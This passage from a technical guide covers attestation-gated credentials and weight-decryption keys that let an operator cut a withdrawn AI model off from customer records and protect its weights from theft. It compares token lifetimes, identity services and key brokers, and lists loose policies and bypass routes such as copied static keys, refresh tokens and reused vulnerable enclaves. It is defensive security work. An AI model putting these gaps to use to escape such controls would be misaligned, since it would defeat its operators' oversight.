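The times are in seconds since the start of 1970, so the token lasts one hour. The `jti` identifies this token, and `cnf` contains the hash of the workload's public key. With mutual TLS, `cnf` would contain the hash of its certificate instead. The model digest isn't necessary for access, but it lets the records service reject tokens for a withdrawn model before they expire.

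The second machine gets an error and no token. Its nonce, key and hardware are all valid, so it would have received a token under a policy that required only an attested machine.

Suppose somebody copies the first machine's token to an ordinary computer at 9:20. The token is valid for another 40 minutes, but the thief can't sign a proof with the private key. If the thief signs with another key, the records service finds that that key's hash isn't a83c…50f1 and returns a 401 error, the web's code for failed authentication. The service must also refuse the token if the thief presents it without a proof, as a bearer token.

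### Other routes to the same access

The issuer's refusal means little if the second machine can use a different credential. Four kinds are common:

| Route | How to find it | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Static service-account keys, which work from any machine | List the keys of every account that can read the records, and search code, disk images and settings for copies | Delete the keys and block the creation of new ones |
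| Refresh tokens, which renew access without new evidence | Check which renewal requests the issuer accepts, and list unexpired refresh tokens | Revoke them, stop issuing them and require evidence at every renewal |
| Older issuers that the records service still trusts | Read the service's list of trusted issuers and signing keys | Remove the old issuers and their keys |
| Cluster identities, which a platform gives to programs or machines without attestation | List the permissions of cluster accounts and of each machine's default account | Remove their access to the records |

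Refresh tokens are easy to overlook because many login systems use them. The DPoP specification by Fett and colleagues binds a refresh token to the DPoP key only for clients that have no login credentials. A client with a password or similar secret proves its identity with that instead and can change its DPoP key, so an attacker who stole both the secret and the refresh token could get a new access token for a key outside the TEE. Even a refresh token tied to the original key lets a workload renew its access after the team withdraws its model.

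The platform often assigns cluster identities by a program's name or location, so an administrator who starts a different program under the same name gets the same identity. Cloud machines may also come with a default account that has broad permissions. Google Cloud's *IAM release notes* describe a partial fix, a setting that prevents anyone from giving default service accounts the powerful Editor or Owner roles. A narrower role could still include access to the records, so the operator has to check those roles as well.

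To find credentials that bypass the new tokens, the operator can start with the past few months of requests for the records, group them by issuer and type of credential, and investigate every group that doesn't use the new tokens. Logs don't show credentials that nobody has used recently, such as an emergency key, so the operator also needs to read the permission lists. The operator needs to check backups and copies made for reporting in the same way, because someone who can read a copy doesn't need the records service.

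Other legitimate callers, such as billing software and support staff, may need customer records without running an AI model. The operator should give them separate, limited permissions and keep their credentials away from the serving machines. For the support assistant, the records service can accept only tokens that come from the new issuer and name a key, and only when the caller proves possession of that key. This also blocks any old credential for the assistant that the search missed.

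Deleting a credential doesn't always end access immediately. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon describes ten trials in which the security company Aikido deleted a Google API key and kept sending requests with it. The keys worked for about 8 to 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another, so a single failed request doesn't prove that a key has stopped working. Google declined to change this. Deleted service-account keys stopped working in about five seconds, so the delay depends heavily on the type of credential. Leon advises allowing 30 minutes for an API key's deletion to take effect and watching for use of the key during that time.

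### How long a withdrawn digest stays usable

The new tokens have a delay of their own. When the release team withdraws a model, machines running it may still hold valid tokens, and for a short time they may be able to get new ones. The longest delay is the sum of four times:

longest delay = policy propagation + cached result lifetime + token lifetime + clock tolerance

Policy propagation is the time the updated list takes to reach the verifier. The cached result lifetime applies if the issuer stores a successful result and reuses it when the same workload asks for another token. Clock tolerance is the extra time the records service allows after a token expires, in case its clock differs from the issuer's. Suppose these are 5, 10, 60 and 1 minutes. In the worst case, each step happens just before its deadline:

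| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The release team withdraws the digest |
| 9:05 | The verifier approves a machine just before the new list arrives |
| 9:15 | The issuer uses the stored result one last time and signs a 60-minute token |
| 10:15 | The token expires |
| 10:16 | The records service stops accepting it |

The withdrawn model can therefore read customer records for up to 5 + 10 + 60 + 1 = 76 minutes.

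The calculation holds only if each number is an enforced maximum. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* says that a change to an access policy typically takes effect in two minutes but may take seven or longer. Changes to group membership can take hours, and removing a member is generally slower than adding one. An operator who withdraws access by removing a machine's account from a group could therefore wait far longer than 76 minutes. The release team's system can enforce the example's five-minute limit by making each signed copy of the approved list expire five minutes after signing. Once its copy expires, a verifier that can't get a newer one has to refuse every machine.

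Long connections can also break the limit. If the records service checks the token only when a connection opens, a workload that keeps the connection open for eight hours has access for eight hours. The IETF architecture warns against relying on an attestation result that is no longer fresh enough. The records service should therefore check the token's expiry on every request.

The issuer should measure the ten-minute cache on its own clock, starting when it receives the result. If it uses the verifier's timestamp and allows another minute for clock differences, the total becomes 77 minutes.

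### Shortening the delay

The operator can shorten the tokens, attest the machine more often or revoke tokens before they expire. With the other numbers unchanged, the choices compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Longest delay | Load on the issuer |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute tokens, results cached for 10 minutes | 76 minutes | 24 tokens per machine per day |
| 10-minute tokens, results cached for 10 minutes | 26 minutes | 144 tokens per machine per day |
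| 60-minute tokens, new evidence for each | 66 minutes | 24 tokens and 24 checks of evidence |
| 10-minute tokens, new evidence for each | 16 minutes | 144 tokens and 144 checks of evidence |
| The records service asks the issuer about every request | 5 minutes | One query for each request |

Repeated attestation does little by itself. If the verifier checks a machine every five minutes while the machine holds an hour-long token, a failed check doesn't cancel the token. The operator has to either block renewal after a failed check or have the failure trigger revocation.

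New evidence at each renewal is also useful because the machine may have changed. It might have loaded an unapproved adapter, which would appear in a runtime register. The cloud provider might also have moved the running VM to another host. Novak and colleagues warn that after a move from Germany to France, the workload's claims may still list its country as Germany.

Removing the cache has little downside when tokens last an hour, because a machine that renews its token hourly benefits from a ten-minute cache only if it also needs tokens for other services. If the operator keeps the cache for that reason, the issuer can make each token expire no later than the verifier's result it is based on. In the worst case, the verifier approves the machine at 9:05, the result and the token both expire at 9:15, and the records service stops accepting the token at 9:16, so the delay is again 16 minutes.

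Active revocation is the quickest option. In token introspection, the records service queries the issuer to check whether a token is still active. If the issuer checks the model digest's current status each time, only the five-minute propagation delay remains. The records service must still check the proof of possession itself, because the issuer doesn't do this during introspection. The records service must also wait for the issuer's response before serving any request, so a slow issuer slows every request.

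Alternatively, the release team can send the records service a list of withdrawn digests, and the service can check the digest in each token against that list. Listing only withdrawn digests is enough because the issuer signs tokens only for digests that were once approved. But if the list doesn't arrive, the service keeps accepting tokens for the withdrawn model until they expire.

For the example, ten-minute tokens with new evidence for each seem the best starting point, though short tokens leave less time to recover from a verifier outage. The 16-minute delay doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem with the token or delivering a message to the records service. The operator can add the list of withdrawn digests for emergencies, such as the discovery of a backdoor, when 16 minutes of access to customer records is too long.

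## Setting up refusal in existing identity services

Most operators already have a service that issues credentials to their programs, and would rather add a rule to it than build a new token issuer. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2025) describes how cloud and container platforms run such services so that nobody has to manage long-lived secrets. These services identify the program requesting access, not the model files it loads later, and none of the systems and proposals below has a dedicated field for the digest of those files.

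Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) makes the same distinction. It requires attestation for the machine and its software, and provenance (a record of where a file came from and how it was built) for the weights. The post gives principles but no settings. The systems below provide part of the hardware checking, but the operator has to add the check on the weights.

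### Google Confidential Space

Confidential Space is a Google Cloud service that runs a container, a program packaged with the files it needs, inside a confidential VM. A workload gets access in four steps:

1. A launcher in the VM gets a signed attestation token from Google's verifier, and fetches a new one every hour.
2. The workload sends this token to Google's Security Token Service.
3. The service tests the token against a condition that the data's owner has set on a workload identity pool, which defines the outside identities the owner accepts.
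4. If the condition is true, the service returns an access token. Otherwise the workload gets an error.

Google calls this exchange workload identity federation. The attestation token serves as the attestation result, and the pool's condition is the issuer's policy.

The running example would have to change to run on Confidential Space. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* lists AMD SEV and Intel TDX as supported hardware, but not the newer AMD SEV-SNP. Confidential Space also supports only one GPU per VM, an NVIDIA H100. The 140 GB model doesn't fit in an H100's 80 GB of memory. The 4-bit version fits, at roughly 35 GB, but it needs its own tests and entry on the approved list.

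Here is a condition that is too loose:

```
assertion.swname == "CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE"
&& "assistant@example.iam.gserviceaccount.com"
   in assertion.google_service_accounts
```

The condition names the product and the account but not the container, so anyone who can start a VM with that account can run any program and any weights. Checking the product through `swname` also doesn't exclude debug images, which have the same `swname` as production ones, according to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*.

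A sound condition adds the missing checks, shown here with invented digests:

```
assertion.swname == "CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE"
&& assertion.dbgstat == "disabled-since-boot"
&& "STABLE" in assertion.submods.confidential_space.support_attributes
&& assertion.hwmodel == "INTEL_TDX"
&& assertion.submods.nvidia_gpu.cc_mode == "ON"
&& assertion.submods.container.image_digest == "sha256:5d18…a7c3"
&& size(assertion.submods.container.cmd_override) == 0
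&& assertion.submods.container.env == {"MODEL_DIGEST": "sha256:2ea9…60f4"}
&& "assistant@example.iam.gserviceaccount.com"
   in assertion.google_service_accounts
```

| Claim | What the check keeps out |
|---|---|
| `dbgstat` | Debug images |
| `support_attributes` | Experimental images and those that Google no longer supports |
| `hwmodel` | Other hardware, including ordinary VMs without memory encryption |
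| `cc_mode` | A GPU with its protection off, or in a developer mode that only imitates it |
| `image_digest` | Any other container |
| `cmd_override` | The approved container started with a different command |
| `env` | A different model digest, or any extra setting |

The last check works around the missing field. The operator passes the expected model digest to the container as an environment variable, and the token includes the variable. If somebody starts the VM with last month's digest, the condition is false and the workload gets no access token. The approved container also hashes the weights at start-up and exits if they don't match the digest, which stops somebody from using last month's weights with the approved digest. The claim proves only which value the container received, so it's useful only if the image named in `image_digest` makes the comparison.

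The operator could instead write the expected digest into the container image, so that `image_digest` covers it. This removes one check but requires a new image for every model. Packing the weights themselves into the image would also work, but the container would be 35 GB.

Google's two pages spell some values differently. The page on conditions gives the TDX value as `INTEL_TDX` and the debug value as `enable`, while the page on claims gives `GCP_INTEL_TDX` and `enabled`. If the operator requires a misspelled value, the service refuses every machine and somebody soon notices. But if the operator writes `assertion.dbgstat != "enable"` and real tokens contain `enabled`, the condition accepts every debug image with no visible error. Both pages give the production value as `disabled-since-boot`, so requiring that value avoids the problem. For the hardware model, the operator should copy the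 value from a real token.

Testing can also leave a condition too loose. Debug images have no support attributes, so Google Cloud tells data owners to remove the support attribute check when they test a workload. Owners can easily forget to restore it. A separate test pool with access only to made-up records avoids editing the real condition.

The choice of support attribute affects how long a machine can run. An image keeps `LATEST` for about a month, after which a workload whose condition requires `LATEST` can fail when the launcher next refreshes its token. `STABLE` lasts about six months, and from 1 April 2027 Google Cloud will remove it at the end of that period. Google Cloud may remove `STABLE` earlier if someone finds a critical vulnerability. An operator who requires `STABLE` therefore has to restart long-running machines on a newer image at least twice a year.

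The condition can also name a signing key instead of an image digest. A Google tutorial presents this as a convenience, since the data's owner no longer has to edit the condition for each new image. But as with WhatsApp's signed reference values, the condition then accepts every image ever signed with that key, including one that loads a withdrawn model. The example's operator should therefore list digests.

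Even the sound condition requires a lot of trust in Google, which runs the host, the verifier and the token service. The claim about TDX firmware shows that the firmware was current when Google began rolling it out, but Google Cloud does not guarantee that its machines keep up with Intel's latest values. The `cc_mode` claim covers only the GPU's driver. This may be acceptable to an operator who worries mainly about outsiders or its own staff, but one who worries about the cloud provider needs a separate verifier.

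The access token is normally a bearer token. An operator who wants key-bound tokens can have its own issuer accept Google's attestation token. A workload can request an attestation token with up to six nonces of 8 to 88 bytes each. A SHA-256 hash written in hexadecimal takes 64 bytes, so there is room for the issuer's nonce, a hash of the workload's public key and the model digest. Google Cloud copies these values from the request without checking them, so the issuer has to check the image digest before relying on them.

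### SPIFFE and SPIRE

Companies that use several clouds often name their programs with SPIFFE, an open standard. In the example, the name might be `spiffe://operator.example/support-assistant`. SPIRE is open-source software that issues certificates and tokens for these names. It has a central server and an agent on each machine, and it makes two checks called attestation, although neither requires a TEE.

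In node attestation, the agent proves to the server which machine it is on. In workload attestation, a program connects to the agent on its own machine. The agent queries the operating system or container platform about the program and records the results as selectors, such as the program's user account or container image. The server keeps registration entries, each of which links a set of selectors to a SPIFFE name. A program gets the credential for that name only if it matches every selector in the entry.

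Selectors prove less than they seem to:

| Selector | What it proves | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| `unix:uid:1000` | The program runs as user 1000 | The program itself |
| `k8s:sa:assistant` | Kubernetes, a system for running containers, started it under this account | The program itself, if an administrator starts another one under the account |
| `k8s:container-image:…` | It runs in a container from this image | Weights loaded from outside the image, and the image itself if the selector uses a tag |
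| `unix:sha256:…` | Its executable file has this hash | Everything else it loads |

The last selector is the most misleading for AI services because many model servers are written in Python. Their executable file is the Python interpreter, and its hash stays the same whatever the server does.

The node plugins differ just as much in what they accept as proof. `join_token` relies on a one-time secret. `aws_iid` and `gcp_iit` use a document in which the cloud provider vouches for the VM. With `tpm_devid`, the agent proves that it holds a key inside a particular TPM. This hardware evidence identifies the machine but not the software it started. None of these plugins checks an SEV-SNP or TDX report. The example's operator would therefore need an external plugin, which SPIRE supports, to send the report to the verifier and turn the approved launch measurement into a selector.

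The operator should also put the agent in the confidential VM's measured image. If the agent ran on the host, the host's administrator could invent selectors. Novak (2026), in *WIMSE Extensions for Trustworthy Workload Identity*, points out that a confidential workload can't trust its host, so any agent that obtains credentials for it has to be part of what the hardware attests.

SPIRE has no selector for a model digest, but the operator can write a workload plugin that produces one. The start-up program hashes the weights and gives the digest to the plugin, which runs beside the agent in the same measured image. The registration entry could then be:

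```
spire-server entry create \
  -parentID spiffe://operator.example/confidential-node \
  -spiffeID spiffe://operator.example/support-assistant \
  -selector unix:user:assistant \
  -selector model:digest:c60d…8b21
```

Here `model` is the operator's own plugin, and `confidential-node` covers only machines with an approved launch measurement. A machine with last month's weights produces a different selector, matches no entry and gets no credential. If the measured configuration already fixes the weights' root hash, as in Tinfoil's system, the operator needs only the node plugin. To withdraw a model, the operator deletes its entry, but certificates that SPIRE has already issued remain valid until they expire, by default an hour after issue.

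A SPIFFE name alone doesn't show which checks a workload passed to get it. Google Cloud's *Configure managed workload identity authentication for Compute Engine*, for example, describes a setup that uses names in the SPIFFE format, where an "attestation policy" determines which attributes Google checks. Whoever runs the records service has to know which checks are required for the names it accepts.

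### The Trustworthy Workload Identity draft

The IETF's WIMSE working group is writing a common format for such credentials. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) defines the Workload Identity Token, a signed token that contains a workload's name and public key. The workload must prove that it holds the private key, and nobody may use the token as a bearer token. According to the minutes of a July 2026 IETF meeting, SPIFFE has adopted this work. The format is still a draft, last revised on 30 October, and it doesn't require hardware evidence.

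*Remote Attestation for Trustworthy Workload Identity*, the 2025 draft by Novak and colleagues, describes how a workload in a TEE could obtain such a credential. It offers four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Who creates the key | How the workload gets its credential |
|---|---|---|
| A | The workload | The verifier obtains it from the issuer and returns it inside the attestation result |
| B | The workload | The workload takes the attestation result to the issuer |
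| C | The workload | The workload sends its evidence to the issuer, which consults the verifier |
| D | A key store | The operator supplies the credential in advance, and the key store releases the private key after attestation |

The token issuer designed for the example uses mechanism C. Mechanism D, which Novak and Birkholz (2026) describe in detail in *Trustworthy Workload Identities WIMSE Profile for Replica Workloads*, suits services that start hundreds of identical machines at once. The machines all share one signing key, so a leak from one compromises every other. Novak and Birkholz call this danger "break-one-break-all" and suggest separate keys for separate groups of machines. The release policy also can't be changed after the key store creates the key, so a policy that includes the model digest would need a new key for every model. These drawbacks aren't justified in the example,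 which has only a few serving machines.

In this scheme, the model digest belongs among the verifier's reference values. The credential contains only a stable name, so an operator who wants the records service to block a withdrawn model early has to add the digest as a custom claim, as in the example's token. Novak suggests a lighter method, in which the relying party uses the credential's unique ID to look up where the workload came from.

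The draft is far from finished, and its security section contains only the word "TODO". Novak and colleagues posted it on 20 October 2025 and reposted it under a new name on 5 November, with an expiry date of 9 May 2026. Two of the three then took up the subject in a second draft, *Trustworthy Enrollment of Secure Credentials*. Novak and colleagues revised the second draft on 21 July 2026, and it expires on 22 January 2027. No working group had adopted it by that month of revision.

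### Alibaba's attestation claims

In the draft by Liu and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, the Workload Identity Token lists the type of TEE and the values of its runtime registers, and it can include a link to the full evidence. The records service then has two ways to check:

- The fast check compares the registers in the token with a local list of approved values. It takes less than a millisecond and is meant for most requests.
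- The deep check downloads the full evidence. The service verifies the hardware's signature, the certificate chain and the firmware's status, and confirms that the evidence matches the registers in the token.

Liu and colleagues recommend the deep check for sensitive data, which would include customer records. The fast check relies entirely on the issuer, because the service receives only the issuer's copy of the measurements.

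The draft defines a register format for Intel TDX but not yet for AMD, so the example's machine couldn't use it. On TDX, the model digest could go in the fourth register, RTMR3, which the draft reserves for applications. The token holds only the register's final value and no list of what went into it, so the operator has to compute the approved value in advance. If the register starts at zero and the loader adds only the model digest, that value is:

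RTMR3 = SHA-384(48 zero bytes joined to SHA-384(model digest))

If the loader also adds an adapter, the value changes, and the operator has to approve each combination separately.

The register format also leaves out TDX's launch measurement, so substituted firmware could extend all four registers with approved values and pass the fast check. Only the issuer, or a deep check that goes beyond the listed steps, would detect the substitution.

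The first of the draft's two weak points is that it defines no cryptographic link between the token's key and the TEE's measurements. If the issuer doesn't compare the keys, an attacker can use key substitution to get a token that passes both the fast check and the deep check, because no step of the deep check compares the keys either. An operator could fix this by having the workload put a hash of its key in the report data, which the records service would compare with the token's key during the deep check. Liu and colleagues say a future version may define such a link.

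The second, mentioned earlier, is that the service skips the attestation check if the claim `attested_environment` is false or absent. An issuer that also serves ordinary programs will issue such tokens legitimately, so the records service needs its own rule:

```
require token.attested_environment == true
require token.tee_type == "intel-tdx"
require token.measurements.registers.rtmr3 in APPROVED_RTMR3
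```

A rival proposal, *WIMSE Workload Attestation* (Reddy and Ritz, 2026), closes both gaps. It puts the evidence or the verifier's result in a separate header on each request. The evidence contains the workload's public key, which must match the one in the token, and uses the unique ID of that request's proof of possession as its nonce. If policy requires attestation and the header is missing, the service must return a 403 Forbidden error, so a malicious proxy can't bypass the check by removing the header.

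This approach requires fresh evidence for every request, which seems too slow for a busy service. The IETF minutes record other objections. One participant said that the evidence has to be tied to the connection and mentioned a known vulnerability. Reddy replied that the nonce already ties the evidence to the request. Another participant considered attesting a platform and a key together very complex.

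Neither proposal has official standing. In June 2026, the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page listed both as related drafts, not as the group's own. Alibaba's draft was still in its first version, dated 25 March. Internet-Drafts expire after six months, so unless Liu and colleagues have revised it since June, it expired on 26 September. Reddy and Ritz's draft expires on 9 December 2026 unless they renew it.

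### Choosing a system

Confidential Space needs the least new code, provided the operator trusts Google and the model fits on one GPU. SPIRE suits an operator who already uses it and can write plugins. For the example's AMD hardware and 140 GB model, the operator's own issuer remains the best choice. It could issue tokens in the WIMSE format, which already requires proof of possession, and add the model digest as a custom claim.

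| System | Hardware evidence | Where the model digest fits | What the operator must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Confidential Space | Built in, checked by Google | An environment variable or the container image | A strict condition, and a container that hashes the weights |
| SPIRE | Only with a suitable node plugin | A custom selector or the launch measurement | Plugins, and an agent inside the measured image |
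| Trustworthy Workload Identity draft | Required before the credential or its key is released | The verifier's reference values | Most of the implementation |
| Alibaba's draft | Register values in the token, full evidence by link | RTMR3 on Intel TDX | A check of the token's key, and a rule that rejects tokens without attestation |
| Reddy and Ritz's draft | Sent with every request | The evidence, through a runtime register or report data | A verifier fast enough to check every request |

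## Withholding the decryption key for the weights

A machine without a token can't read customer records, but it can still run the model, and whoever controls it can copy the weights. A stricter design stores the weights encrypted, and a key broker releases the decryption key only to machines whose attestation evidence passes verification. Any other machine can download the 140 GB of files but can't decrypt them. This works only for private weights, since an attacker can download a public model elsewhere.

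### From encrypted files to a sealed key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a reference design for this exchange. With the example's nonce added, it goes as follows:

1. On the machine where it computed the model digest, the release team creates a random data key and encrypts the 30 weight files with it.
2. The key broker encrypts the data key with a second key, which never leaves the broker. The team uploads this wrapped data key to cloud storage with the encrypted files.
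3. The serving VM starts, downloads the files and creates a key pair inside the TEE.
4. The VM gets a nonce from the broker and requests a hardware report with a hash of the nonce and its public key in the report data.
5. The VM sends the broker its evidence, its public key and the wrapped data key. The verifier checks the evidence.
6. If the evidence passes, the broker unwraps the data key, encrypts it to the VM's public key and sends it back.
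7. The VM recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and checks their digest before loading them.

The use of two keys is known as envelope encryption, and it means that the broker handles one short key instead of 140 GB:

wrapped key = Encrypt(broker's key, data key)

sealed key = Encrypt(VM's public key, data key)

Sealing the key matters because the host carries all traffic between the VM and the broker. Someone who relays the VM's evidence receives only a sealed key, which they can't open without the private key inside the TEE.

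Before releasing the key, the broker can check that the VM's measured configuration contains the expected digest, as in Tinfoil's system. It can't check the digest of the loaded weights, because the VM can't read them until it has the key. The VM therefore has to compare the two digests itself after decryption.

Each release should have its own data key. The broker can then withdraw one model without affecting the others, and a machine approved for one model can't open another. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that every encryption method has a limit on how much data one key can safely protect, and that large models may exceed it. AES-GCM, a common method that also detects changes, can encrypt at most about 69 GB as a single message. The example's 140 GB model is too large to encrypt as one message, but each of its 30 files would fit.

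The release team still has an unencrypted copy, which a thief could take without contacting the broker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying that copy after encryption, or finishing training and encrypting the weights inside a TEE so that no unencrypted copy exists outside it.

### How a key differs from a token

The two kinds of refusal protect different things:

| | Refusing a token | Withholding the key |
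|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Services the model calls, such as customer records | The weights |
| When it acts | At every renewal, or every ten minutes in the example | When the machine starts |
| What a refused machine can do | Run the model without customer records | Store files it can't read |
| How access ends | The token expires | The key doesn't expire |
| What a leak gives away | Nothing without the private key, and otherwise minutes of access | Every copy of the weights encrypted with that key |

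Suppose the release team withdraws the model at 9:00 and the broker refuses all further requests. A machine that started at 8:00 already has the decrypted weights in GPU memory, so it can keep running the model for months, though it can't reload it after a restart. Its access to customer records ends by 9:16, when its last token expires.

Re-encrypting the files with a new key doesn't undo a leak, because anyone with the old data key can still open old copies. The operator should therefore withhold the key to protect the weights from theft and use short-lived tokens to cut off a withdrawn model.

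An attacker may also steal the encrypted files and wait for the key to leak or the encryption to fail, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "harvest now, decrypt later". A malicious host could record the sealed key too. If the VM's key pair uses RSA, a future quantum computer could recover the data key from that recording.

### Anthropic's confidential inference design

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a model owner, a customer and a cloud provider who don't trust one another. The program in the TEE is a general-purpose loader that decrypts and runs whichever model it receives. Anyone can inspect the loader's image, so the image can't contain secrets. The loader must also use the weights only to run the model.

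All three parties need to check the loader's source code and confirm that the running program matches it. If the model owner builds the program alone, the customer can't rule out a hidden function that leaks questions, and if the cloud provider builds it, the model owner can't rule out one that leaks weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's first solution is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and compares the results.

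They discuss three places for the key broker:

| Location | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | It may check TEE evidence without extra code | The provider, or anyone who takes over the owner's account, could decrypt the weights |
| The model owner's own machine | An attacker in the cloud account can't edit the release policy | The owner has to build a secure broker and protect its connection to the cloud |
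| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the TEE | The owner still has to build the broker, and some TEEs have no permanent storage for its keys |

The third option follows the advice of the research organisation RAND for models whose theft would be especially dangerous. In the example, the operator's own machine seems best, because the operator doesn't fully trust the cloud provider and already runs a verifier that can check the evidence.

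The broker should log every key it releases. For an especially risky model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the broker offline until a machine needs to load the weights. This gives an attacker fewer chances to request the key, but an automatic restart would have to wait for the broker to come online.

Withdrawing approval from old software is even more urgent for decryption keys than for tokens. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the reuse of a retired, flawed image "bring your own vulnerable enclave". An attacker who uses such an image to get a token gains access that the operator can cut off, but one who uses it to get the key from a key broker can keep the weights.

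### AWS KMS with Nitro attestation

Amazon's AWS Key Management Service (KMS) can act as the broker. It accepts signed attestation documents from Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated environments, and from NitroTPM, which provides similar attestation for ordinary cloud machines. When a decryption request includes such a document, KMS encrypts its response with the public key in the document. KMS doesn't accept AMD's attestation reports, so the example's machine would need changes to use it.

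AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* shows how to require a particular enclave image. With an invented hash, the important part of the key's policy is:

```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Action": "kms:Decrypt",
"Condition": {
  "StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
    "kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384": "71c8…e05d"
  }
}
```

This statement doesn't allow a request with the wrong image or no attestation document. Other conditions can check individual measurements, such as the kernel's. AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* lists equivalent conditions for ordinary cloud machines. The image hash covers the model only if the image contains the weights or a check of their digest.

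AWS does not require attestation by default. According to its *Default key policy*, a key created through the API without a policy is given one with a single statement, which grants the owner's account full access. The account's administrators can then let any of its users or programs decrypt with the key.

Adding the attestation condition in a second statement doesn't close this route, because KMS allows a request if either statement permits it. The security tool Prowler therefore checks that every statement allowing sensitive operations on an enclave's key has an attestation condition.

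AWS suggests changing the default statement so that it allows everything except `kms:Decrypt`. This is too weak for valuable weights, because it still allows `kms:ReEncrypt`. An attacker could use it to re-encrypt the data key under their own KMS key and then decrypt it. The attacker could also edit the policy. It's safer to list the few administrative actions that staff need and to require two people for any change to the policy.

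AWS warns that if the account's access has been removed completely, deleting the key's only permitted user makes the key unmanageable. The owner then has to ask AWS Support to restore access. This helps owners recover from mistakes, but an operator who distrusts the provider may not want AWS to have this ability.

### Azure secure key release

Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's key service, can release a key to a TEE if the key is stored in a hardware security module and marked as exportable. In Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*, the owner attaches a release policy when creating the key. The VM sends its evidence to Microsoft's verifier, and Key Vault compares the claims in the result with the policy. If they satisfy the policy, Key Vault encrypts the key with the TEE's RSA public key and releases it.

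The policy in Microsoft's walkthrough requires that the machine be an AMD SEV-SNP VM and that Microsoft's verifier rate it as a compliant Azure confidential VM. Neither condition identifies the software. The caller also needs permission to request a release, but anyone who can grant that permission to a different confidential VM can get the key.

One of the tighter policies in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* names a single VM but doesn't restrict what software that VM runs. Another, for containers, requires the hash of a policy that describes which containers may run and how. The operator would want something like the container example, with the expected model digest in the container's settings.

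Copying an example policy without testing it is risky. One of Microsoft's policies would reject a valid VM because it requires `sevsnpvm` at the top level of the attestation result. The sample result in the walkthrough has `azurevm` there and `sevsnpvm` in an inner section.

Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent about which services can act as verifier. According to the page on secure key release, Key Vault works only with Microsoft's attestation service, but *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* allows for other services that produce results in the expected format. An operator who wants to use its own verifier should first test whether Key Vault accepts it.

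Microsoft's reference for creating keys lists the release policy as optional. A non-exportable key without a policy can't leave Key Vault, so Key Vault refuses release by default. However, the release policy controls only export. Anyone with ordinary permission to decrypt can have Key Vault decrypt a wrapped data key without attestation. The walkthrough sensibly gives the VM permission only to release the key, and the operator has to make sure that no other account has permission to decrypt.

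An attestation result from Microsoft's verifier stays valid for eight hours, so a machine that passed at 9:00 may still get the key at 16:59 if the policy hasn't changed. The sample policy is also marked as changeable, so someone with enough access to the key can replace it. A permanent policy prevents that, but if it specifies the exact software, every software update requires a new key.

### The Confidential Containers key broker

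Confidential Containers is an open-source project for running containers inside TEEs. Its broker, Trustee, uses two policies. The attestation policy compares the evidence with reference values and rates the machine, and the resource policy decides which secrets to release to it.

Confidential Containers' *Policies* describes a surprisingly loose default. The resource policy releases any secret to any machine with evidence from a real TEE, whatever software the TEE is running. An operator may forget to supply reference values, in which case the attestation policy usually gives a bad rating, but the default resource policy ignores the rating. A stricter policy requires a good one:

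```
default allow = false
allow if {
    input["submods"]["cpu0"]["ear.status"] == "affirming"
}
```

This example checks only the main processor, so an operator with a confidential GPU has to add a condition for the GPU's evidence. The resource policy can also read settings that the host passes to the VM at boot and the hardware includes in its report. Those settings could include the expected model digest, provided the VM's software checks the weights against it.

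NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes a test in which Trustee refuses a request with fake evidence and returns the error `PolicyDeny`. Trustee also refuses such a request under its default policy, so the test doesn't show that it would refuse a real TEE running the wrong software. NVIDIA also notes that the installation file for version 0.21.0 downloads whichever Trustee images currently have the tag `latest`. An operator who pins the model should also pin the Trustee images by digest.

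Even a strict check of the launch measurement can fail to distinguish between programs that share a VM. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that all the containers on one of its machines have the same launch measurement, so that check alone would have let any container fetch another's key. The company's system therefore also identifies the container's image and start-up arguments before releasing a key.

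The three services compare as follows:

| Service | A strict policy requires | With no policy set |
|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | An approved enclave image or boot measurement | The owner's account controls decryption, without attestation |
| Azure Key Vault | Approved claims from the attestation result | The key can't leave, but permitted accounts can decrypt with it |
| Confidential Containers | A good rating for the processor and GPU, and the expected digest | Any real TEE gets the key |

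### The Weight Custody Manifest

A model's builder may want to let customers run the model on their own machines without letting them copy it. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification for this purpose that has not yet reached version 1.0. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by an OPAQUE executive, explains how it works.

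The manifest identifies the weights and contains the release policy, which lists the accepted measurements of the serving software and the hardware evidence required. Both the model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key broker, sign the manifest. Neither can loosen the conditions alone, as long as the broker accepts only the manifest they agreed on.

The broker releases the key through much the same exchange as in the example, with a single-use challenge as the nonce.

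The published example runs this decision twice with the same manifest. In the first run, the workload reported an approved measurement and the program returned `key released = True`. The second run used a measurement for modified serving software, and the program returned `key released = False` with the reason `measurement not in accepted_measurements`.

The specification also requires a running workload to renew its authorization at a set interval. If it fails to do so, it must stop serving and wipe its key. This partly solves the problem of revoking a key, but it relies on the approved software to follow these rules and on a clock that the host can't change. The software must also wipe the decrypted weights, or they will remain in GPU memory after the key is gone. Renewal can't recover a key or weights that someone has already copied.

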